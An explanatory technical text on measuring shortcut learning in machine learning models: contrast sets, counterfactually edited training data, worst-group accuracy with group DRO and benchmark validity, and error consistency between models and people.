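*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that anyone who builds a language test should also build a *contrast set*, which contains slightly edited versions of the test's examples. The edits usually change the correct answer. Formally, a contrast set is a sample of inputs x′ within some distance ε of an original input x, together with their correct answers. Distance between sentences is hard to define, so in practice experts judged what counted as a small change.

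Experts, usually the people who had created the original data, edited items from ten test sets. Most edits took one to three minutes, and at that rate 1,000 edits would take about 17 to 50 hours. The experts didn't choose edits based on whether a model got them wrong, because that would have tailored the test to one model's mistakes, as happened with ImageNet-A.

Some of the edits targeted known patterns in the data. Questions in DROP, for example, require counting or arithmetic on a passage. The most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2. When a question asks which of two events came first, the events usually appear in the passage in the order they happened, so Gardner and colleagues swapped the order of events, or their dates.

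The table shows five of the ten datasets. The DROP accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP | counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
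| NLVR2 | is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| UD English | which earlier word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The last row shows the clearest sign of a shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Choosing at random between the two words would give a consistency of 25%, but the parser scored only 17.3%. It must often have made the same choice for both sentences, as it would if it relied on the words up to "with" and made little use of what followed.

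The BoolQ errors look different because they were concentrated in a minority of sets. Each set contains the original item and, on average, nearly five edited ones. If the errors were independent, a model this accurate would have a consistency of about 17%, but its actual consistency was 59.0%.

Models may score lower on the edited items partly because those items are harder, but difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the drop. On four of the datasets, the researchers tested themselves on items that colleagues had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores there fell by 4.6 to 15.2. Results on DROP also suggest that difficulty isn't the main cause. Some edits added a reasoning step, which should make a question harder, yet the model scored higher on those (67.5) than on edits that changed the order of events (47.3).

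All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores are history. The method is still in use.

### Edited reviews as training data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edited text for training as well as testing. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDb film reviews while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

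After removing failed revisions, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, on their revised versions, or on both:

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (one weight per word) | original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear | revised | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Linear | both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
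| BERT | revised | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| BERT | both | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. Its weights suggest this was because it treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The workers had no reason to edit those words when they changed a review's sentiment, so the words stayed in place. When the original and revised reviews are combined for training, such words appear about equally often in positive and negative reviews, and the classifier stops relying on them. The extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement, since training on twice as many original reviews raised accuracy on revised reviews only to 54.3%.

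BERT lost much less, perhaps because its pretraining had included text in which these patterns did not hold. Training on both kinds of review also helped it classify text from other sources. It reached 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on the same number of original film reviews alone. Most of the other classifiers also improved on the new sources, but not in every case.

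Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit pairs of sentences for natural language inference, the task that HANS tests. A classifier given only the second sentence of each pair could not do the task as intended, but it still got 69.0% of the unedited pairs right. When workers rewrote the first sentence to change the correct answer, its accuracy fell to 15.4%. This is below the roughly 33% expected from guessing because the unchanged second sentence still pointed to the old answer. BERT, which was given both sentences, fell from 90.4% accuracy on the unedited pairs to 54.3% on the same edited ones.

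### Counting from memory

Vision-language models can answer many questions about familiar objects without using much of the image. A model that recognises a dog can say it has four legs without counting them. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited images so that the usual answer was wrong. They added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a chessboard, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The full set has 1,392 images on seven topics, including flags and optical illusions.

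Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unedited images correctly. On the edited images, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the answer Vo and colleagues had defined in advance as biased. For animals with an extra leg, average accuracy was 2.12%.

The models' internal features did contain the leg count. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, and it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. The problem therefore seems to be reliance rather than cue sensitivity. When they removed the backgrounds, or made them very different from the originals, the models' accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of biased answers fell to 35.12%.

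But a model could get a perfect score on the unedited images from memory alone, without being able to count. Some of the edited images also require long counts, such as the rows and columns of a Go board, which a model might get wrong even without a misleading memory. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps most counts small. It uses 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, to test 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5.

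The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the edited ones. People saw each image for only a few seconds, and the majority answer of 25 people per image was correct 98.9% of the time on normal images and 97.5% on edited ones. Given the models' two averages, they must have answered both images in a pair correctly between 41.1% and 49.5% of the time, on average. In about 77% of their errors on edited images, the models gave the usual count for that object, whereas ordinary miscounting would produce a wider spread of wrong answers.

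Models that did well on normal images did not always do well on edited ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal images (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones, below the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. Models gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64–67% of images) than when one was added (22–36%).

Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name in the prompt was not the main cause. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had unrealistic counts. The main results come from models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised the accuracy of four of the open-weight models by an average of 3.8 points, but the closed models might gain more.

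The wording of the question can make this test harder. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the usual answer in the prompt before asking about the image. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the edited ones. That drop reflects both the model's reliance on memory and its response to a misleading reminder, so it isn't directly comparable with results from neutral questions. The images include brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI scan than the surrounding tissue. Showing cropped or enlarged views of the edited region helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little or negative effect on several open-weight models.

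### Finding out what to edit

In all of these studies, people decided which details to change. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step for text classifiers. It also separates two easily confused questions, whether a pattern predicts the label in the data and whether a particular model uses that pattern.

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
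2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label, first in one part of the data and then in another.
3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the answer still holds.
4. The classifier under test scores both versions.

The effect of an edit is

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

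where x is the original, x′ the edited version and y the label that the pattern predicts. Suppose a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 80% when the second sentence contains "never", and 65% after a rewording that keeps the meaning. Then Δp is −15 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a confirmed shortcut if the average drop is more than 3 points and statistically significant.

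The experiments tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, on natural language inference. Both are old models, chosen because earlier research had already identified the shortcuts they use. The procedure narrowed 625 proposed patterns to ten and confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effect, an average of −15.0 points, came from word overlap between the two sentences, the shortcut that HANS was built to expose. Retraining BERT to account for the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

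The test did not confirm every strong pattern in the data as a shortcut. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", but the test did not show that either model used this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models probably don't use it. But they had only 27 usable pairs, and the average drop was about 7 points, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

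In film reviews, the procedure identified words such as "terrible" and "superb". Removing them while preserving the sentiment had no significant effect on BERT in any of 13 tests. This makes sense because such words predict the label by expressing the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. BERT could apparently detect it from other wording too.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two steps to RewardBench2, which contains chatbot answers marked as preferred or rejected. In one part, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. They had no model to test with edited answers, so this finding is only about the data.

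### A tag that triggers a web search

Edits can also reveal shortcuts in the steps a system takes to reach an answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. Training rewarded only correct final answers. In one training run, every factual question, but no mathematics problem, began with a made-up tag that looked like a web index entry.

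They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the tag, an edit that should make no difference. Adding the tag raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the shortcut. A model trained on the same questions without the tag searched only 1.5% of the time with the tag present in the test, so the tag had little effect until training paired it with search.

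A formatting cue also increased searching. In another run, the factual questions ended with an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of markers. Adding this instruction to harder mathematics problems raised the search rate from 1.7% to 23.4%. On GSM8K, the search rate rose from 0% to 9.5%, and this time accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Yang and colleagues did not get the same result with tags that suggested programming. When they attached these tags to the mathematics problems in training, the model did not learn to run Python on factual questions with the same tags. They attribute this to the model's competence, which had improved a lot on factual questions during training but hardly at all on mathematics. The tags' meaning also seemed to matter, because programming tags attached to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

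The shortcut appeared when at least 80% of the training examples with the formatting cue were search questions, and largely disappeared at 70% or below. It also disappeared when the training procedure subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. These results come from one small model and one training run per condition. Because only two tools were compared, the difference between them could have causes other than competence.

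### What else did the edit change?

A matched set isolates one detail only if the edit changes nothing else, which is hard to achieve in text. Rewording a sentence to avoid "never" may also change its length and rhythm. When several patterns occurred in the same sentence pair, Ravuru and Srivastava usually had the language model remove them together, so the measured effect of one pattern can include the effects of others. Cue suppression, which weakens texture or shape throughout an image, has a similar problem.

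Edited text can also have cues of its own. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT distinguished revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The linear classifier trained on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, while the one trained on originals scored 80.0% on originals. The workers may therefore have expressed sentiment in more obvious words than the original reviewers did. A model trained on such edits could learn the workers' habits instead of the intended solution. The edited sentence pairs were much harder to tell from the originals.

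Like the models under test, image generators tend to fall back on the familiar version of an object. Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo and often got the usual four, so people had to check every image. Alzahrani and colleagues generated both the normal and the edited images, so an artificial look can't explain the difference in results, though traces of the edit might.

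Editors can test only the shortcuts they think of. Two workers given the same review changed largely different words, with an overlap that averaged 25.5% and was even lower for long reviews. Another team would have produced a noticeably different test. A cue that nobody thinks to edit stays the same throughout the set, so a test made of invariance edits will never reveal that the model relies on it. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that a contrast set can show that a model's rule is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. Automation widens the search but doesn't remove this limit. The patterns in UNMASK must be short pieces of code, which rules out shortcuts based on topic or style.

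People can disagree about the correct answer to an edited item. On the images from Vo and colleagues, people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. Alzahrani and colleagues criticise earlier counting tests for including ambiguous images. A reviewer checked 100 of the edits behind the UNMASK results and found that 94 kept the correct answer. Five of the other six were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reviewer might have accepted them.

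Such errors lower consistency more than accuracy, because a model that answers every question in a set correctly still fails the whole set if one answer key is wrong. If 2% of the answer keys were wrong, independently of one another, a perfect model would score 98% on accuracy but only 92% on consistency for sets of four.

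## How does a model do on the cases where the shortcut fails?

Editing items one by one takes work, but an ordinary test set may already contain the cases an evaluator needs. If some of its photographs show cows on sand, the evaluator can score those separately.

*Worst-group accuracy*, a stratified measure, extends this to every combination of label and cue. Each test item has a label y, such as cow or camel, and a value a of an unintended cue, such as grass or sand in the background. Each pair (a, y) defines a group. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. The background suggests the right answer in two of them and the wrong answer in the other two. The score of a model f is its accuracy in whichever group it handles worst:

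worst-group accuracy = min_g (1/n_g) Σ 1[f(x_i) = y_i]

Here n_g is the number of test items in group g, and the sum covers only those items. The evaluator has to know the background of every test image, but the model receives only the image.

| Group | Items | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 98% | 441 |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 50% | 25 |
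| Camels on sand | 450 | 96% | 432 |

This model's average accuracy on the 1,000 test items is 91.8%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. The average is high despite this because cows on sand and camels on grass make up only a tenth of the test. If the model got all of them wrong, its average would still be 87.3%.

### How precise is the lowest score?

The 40% comes from 20 correct answers out of 50, so a 95% confidence interval for the model's true accuracy on cows on sand runs from about 28% to 54%. For the 450 cows on grass, the interval is narrower, about 96% to 99%. The worst group is often rare, so its accuracy, which is the headline score, tends to be among the least precise figures in the test.

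Taking the minimum also biases the score downwards. Chance pushes each group's measured accuracy above or below its true value, and the minimum tends to pick a group that had bad luck. In symbols, if a_g is the true accuracy in group g and â_g the measured one,

E[min_g â_g] ≤ min_g a_g

If a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 50 test items, its expected worst-group accuracy is about 74% with four groups and about 71% with ten. With 500 items in each of ten groups, it is about 77%. Dividing the same test set more finely therefore lowers worst-group accuracy even if the model does equally well everywhere. One remedy is to choose the worst group using half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half, though this may select the wrong group.

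### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most research on worst-group accuracy uses the same two image collections. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest. That leaves 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, compared with roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water and 3,500 landbirds on land.

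The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure well. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they calculate average accuracy.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the unintended cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%, show blond men.

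In 2019, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but scored 60.0% in its worst group. Another, trained on CelebA, averaged 94.8% and scored 41.1% in its worst group. Both used ordinary training (*empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM), which minimises the average error over all training examples. They classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, so they had fitted the rare ones without learning a rule that worked on new images.

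### Training on the worst group's loss

If developers know the groups, they can train for the worst one directly. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the highest group loss:

min_θ max_g (average loss of the model with weights θ on group g)

The training procedure keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It scales the example's update to the model by its group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence.

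Group DRO alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9% but left CelebA at 41.1%. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves almost nothing for the method to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder by stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights. With the penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the common images at the expense of the rare ones.

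Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is now the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The table gives their results after tuning each method. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training that draws equally often from every group. In MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the cue is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions.

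| Dataset | Ordinary: average / worst | Equal sampling: average / worst | Group DRO: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between one and four points, as one would expect if the cue helps on data like the training set.

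### Scores since then

Most recent work is on matching these results with fewer group labels. The next table combines worst-group accuracies from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026), and *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

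| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 69.1% | 57.6% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | Garg and colleagues |
| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | validation | 92.1% | 86.9% | Garg and colleagues |
| ExMap | none | 92.5% | 84.4% | Garg and colleagues |
| Neural classification trees | none | 88.0% | 86.1% | Garg and colleagues |
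| NSF | none | 91.1% | 84.3% | Li and colleagues |
| MARLA | none | 90.1% | 82.8% | Gourabathina and colleagues |

On Waterbirds, methods without group labels now do about as well as group DRO. On CelebA they remain three to seven points behind.

Differences of a point or two between methods mean little, because even the baseline varies between papers. For ordinary training on CelebA, Garg and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 40.3%, Li and colleagues 47.2%, and Gourabathina and colleagues 57.6%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also varies, from 97.3% in two of the papers to 84.1% in the third, probably because the third does not weight the groups by their training proportions.

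Most of these scores are for ResNet-50, a 2015 architecture, so they reflect progress in training methods more than in models. A newer architecture doesn't remove the problem. When Li and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, it scored 67.1% on its worst group. Their correction raised this to 89.1%.

### Do the benchmarks agree on which method is best?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the standard benchmarks often rank methods differently, which makes it hard for a developer to choose a method for a new dataset. In published results for 22 methods, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the second lowest on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied surroundings. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.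 A ceiling effect can't explain this, because scores on both benchmarks had standard deviations of about six points.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training must fail on it, so accuracy should differ between groups. They measure this with the standard deviation of an ordinary model's group accuracies.
- It must separate the methods. Here they use the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies.
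- It must agree with benchmarks that pose a similar problem and disagree with those that don't. They call this *convergent validity*.

The third requirement needs a measure of how similar two problems are. The correlation between cue and label isn't enough, since a network that sees only greyscale images can't use colour however well colour predicts the label. What matters is also how easily the model can learn the cue and how easily it can learn the intended solution. Bell and colleagues therefore train the same architecture twice and compare the results on the worst test group:

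K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X and Y are the images and labels of that group. M_ERM is the model trained in the ordinary way. M_RW is trained with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group, so that following the cue no longer helps. For a single image, if M_RW gives the correct label a probability of 80% and M_ERM gives it 20%, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is 1.39. A K near zero means reweighting makes little difference, so the cue is not the main source of difficulty.

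As expected, strengthening the link between bird and background in Waterbirds raised K, as did adding noise to the birds, while adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it. Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, also had a K of 1.32.

One test of a benchmark's convergent validity measures how strongly methods' scores on it correlate with their scores on other benchmarks, and whether that correlation falls as the difference in K grows. A steeper fall indicates higher convergent validity.

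| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, a dataset for studying the role of backgrounds, failed all three requirements. Ordinary training did about equally well on all its groups, so there was no worst group to improve and the methods scored much the same. MNLI and Animals vs. Plants met the first two requirements but failed the third. Bell and colleagues had built Animals vs. Plants as a test case that a sound procedure should reject, because its cue is whether the species comes from Asia or Europe, which a model can hardly tell from the picture.

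The verdict on MNLI is weaker. Bell and colleagues used BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, and they warn against comparing K values between the two because K depends on the model. But they had only one other text benchmark, so MNLI's convergent validity must rest partly on such comparisons. The requirements also have no fixed thresholds. Animals vs. Plants passed the second requirement with a spread of 3.0 points, while ImageNetBG failed it with 2.2.

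NICO++ had a K of −0.47, which helps explain why its results disagree with those from Waterbirds. Reweighting made the model slightly worse on NICO++, so suppressing a shortcut is of little use there. For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K and using the best method from the benchmark with the closest value. On five of eight datasets, choosing a method this way did at least as well as two ways of averaging over benchmarks. The gains were usually below two points, and on one dataset the choice was nearly eight points worse than the best alternative.

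They also argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, can harm people who don't fit them.

### Eight training images of the rare case

Waterbirds and CelebA have validation sets with plenty of rare cases, which developers can use to tune their methods. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with much less data, as a hospital might have to. For most of their datasets, they kept 800 training and 200 validation images and made the cue match the label 98% of the time in at least one class. Each rare group then had eight training images and two validation images. The test sets were larger and had more rare cases.

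The uncorrected networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch. They were highly accurate on the validation images overall, but in several cases their worst-group accuracy on the test set was below 10%.

With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 50% gets both right 25% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80% misses at least one 36% of the time. Delzer and Bender conclude that groups this small are unreliable for choosing between models or settings. Small groups also make test results less precise. Delzer and Bender's test set for hair colour has 20,260 photographs but only 165 in the smallest group, so a measured accuracy of 80% there has a margin of error of about six points.

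Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* was the most consistent. An image generator edits each photograph until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited photograph to the training set with its original label. This can add examples to a rare group even when the training data contain none, whereas group DRO and DFR need at least some.

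The comparison was somewhat uneven. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on balanced data. In most cases, DFR had only 32 images for retraining, all of which the network had already seen, and Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective.

### Finding the groups automatically

Someone has to suspect a cue and label it before anyone can calculate worst-group accuracy, but the labels used for training don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on CelebA using group DRO, with the label "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, added. Trained on the resulting 64 groups, the model still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

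Many methods try to do without cue labels by looking at a model's mistakes. If a model follows the cue with probability 1 − ε, and the cue matches the label with probability ρ, the share of rare-group items among its errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 0.049/0.068, or 72%, although such items make up 5% of the data. Garg and colleagues use this in their neural classification trees. After a first round of training, they split each class into an "easy" branch for images the network got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. The network then learns to predict both the class and the branch.

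The hard branch for landbirds captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and CelebA's hard branch for blond hair captured 73.3% of the blond men. But a branch that captures most of a rare group can still consist mainly of other images. Up to 7.7% of the landbirds on land also left the easy branch. At the training set's proportions, the hard branch could contain about 270 of them and only 150 landbirds on water. Its accuracy would then be a poor measure of accuracy on the rare group.

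Li and colleagues use the network's internal features instead, in the method listed above as NSF. They average the features of each class and flag any image that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. A landbird on water, for example, may lie closer to the typical waterbird. In their mathematical model, this separates the groups only if

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

where B is the strength of the unintended cue relative to the intended one. When ρ is 0.95, B need only exceed about 1.05. When ρ is 0.6, it must exceed about 2.24, so a cue that is only loosely tied to the label can escape detection.

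Some methods that seem to need no group labels use them to choose settings. "Just train twice" (JTT) trains an ordinary model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. Its published worst-group accuracies are 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Those results relied on group labels in the validation set to choose settings, although Li and colleagues list them as results without group labels. When Gourabathina and colleagues tuned JTT without those labels, it scored 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, where their ordinary training scored 57.6%.

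### When one shortcut replaces another

Suppose the photographs of cows and camels also carry watermarks from two photographers, and that background and watermark each match the label 95% of the time, independently. A model that classifies by background alone scores 0% on cows on sand and camels on grass. The developer balances the backgrounds, and the retrained model uses the watermark instead. Because the watermark matches the label 95% of the time in every group defined by background, worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 95%, although the model still doesn't use the animal. The developer would see this failure only by grouping the photographs by watermark.

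Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that methods that reduce reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

Grouping the test photographs by label and every suspected cue would catch the switch, but the groups quickly become tiny as cues are added. In the example, background and watermark are both misleading in only 0.25% of photographs, so a test set of 1,000 would contain two or three such cases, split between cows and camels.

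Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, for any division of the data into groups, there is at least one group whose omission from group DRO has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training solves the problem for the remaining groups as well as group DRO can, or some solution to that problem does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The theorem doesn't imply that every omission causes harm. On CheXpert, for example, group DRO given only patients' race reached 69.6% in the worst combination of race and gender, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training.

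### Low scores without a shortcut

Worst-group accuracy can also be low because one class is rare. If few patients in the training data are ill, a model may learn to label uncertain cases "healthy", and it will then have low accuracy on every group of ill patients. Gourabathina and colleagues also tested a method that retrains the classifier with balanced classes and uses no information about groups. It raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6% on CheXpert, about as high as any method they tested there, and by 12 points on CelebA. Much of the original deficit, especially on CheXpert, may therefore come from class imbalance rather than a link between the label and a demographic cue.

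This also makes K harder to interpret. Weighting examples inversely to group size balances the classes as well as the groups, so a high K can reflect imbalance in either. In Bell and colleagues' own results, a method designed for imbalanced classes did best on CheXpert.

Wrong labels distort measured accuracy especially in small groups. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 dark-haired men and 100 blond men, and annotators get the hair colour wrong 1% of the time. The group labelled "blond men" then contains 99 blond men and 100 dark-haired ones. A model that classified every photograph correctly would score about 50% in that group and 99.99% among the men labelled dark-haired. CelebA's real error rate may differ, but Delzer and Bender note that its labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate.

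The difficulty of the intended task also matters. Li and colleagues swapped the two CelebA attributes, so the network predicted gender and hair colour became the unintended cue. The four groups stayed the same, but a network trained the ordinary way scored 90.6% in the worst group, compared with 47.2% when predicting hair colour. Gender may be easier to recognise in these photographs than hair colour, and men and women are also more evenly represented than blond and dark hair.

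Removing the suspected cue from the same items helps distinguish these explanations. For example, when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds with grey, most of the worst group's errors disappeared. The birds and their labels had not changed, so neither hard-to-recognise birds nor wrong labels could have caused those errors.

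## How is error consistency between models and people calculated?

*Error consistency* measures how much two observers' errors fall on the same items, which their accuracies alone don't show. The observers can be a model and a person, two people, or two models. The measure requires only their answers to the same items, whereas worst-group accuracy requires someone to suspect a cue and label it.

### Agreement beyond chance

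Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted Cohen's kappa in *Beyond accuracy*. Social scientists use this statistic to compare two people's answers to a questionnaire. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann reduced every answer to right or wrong before comparing, so the number of possible answers doesn't matter. Error consistency counts the items that both observers get right as well as the items both get wrong.

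Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 items right and a model gets 60 right:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The observed agreement is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, here (54 + 14)/100, or 0.68. Much of this would occur even if the two had nothing in common, simply because both are right more often than not. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement would be

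c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. In the example this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56. Two independent observers with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of items, which is why raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity.

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that accuracy-blind arithmetic allows:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

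The example gives (0.68 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.27. A κ of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same items, 0 means their failures overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative κ means their failures overlap less than chance predicts.

The formula can also be written in terms of disagreement, as 1 − κ = (1 − c_obs)/(1 − c_exp). The person and the model disagree on 32 items, which is 73% of the 44 expected if their errors were independent. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, estimates a similar ratio by simulating 100 artificial responders for each model, with the same accuracy as the model but randomly placed errors.

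Participants' errors can agree simply because everyone saw the items in the same order. People make more mistakes as they tire, so their errors would cluster on the items near the end. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each participant.

### How accuracy limits κ

The person in the example gets 20 more items right than the model, so the two must disagree on at least 20. In general, observed agreement is at least |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. Here it must be between 0.40 and 0.80, so κ must be between −0.36 and 0.55. κ reaches 0.55 if the model fails on every item that the person missed, and it can't go higher because the model still makes 20 errors that the person doesn't.

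Two equally accurate observers can reach a κ of 1, but they can reach −1 only if both are right exactly half the time. If both are 90% accurate, each makes ten errors in 100 items. Even if they never make an error on the same item, both are right on the other 80, so κ falls only to −0.11.

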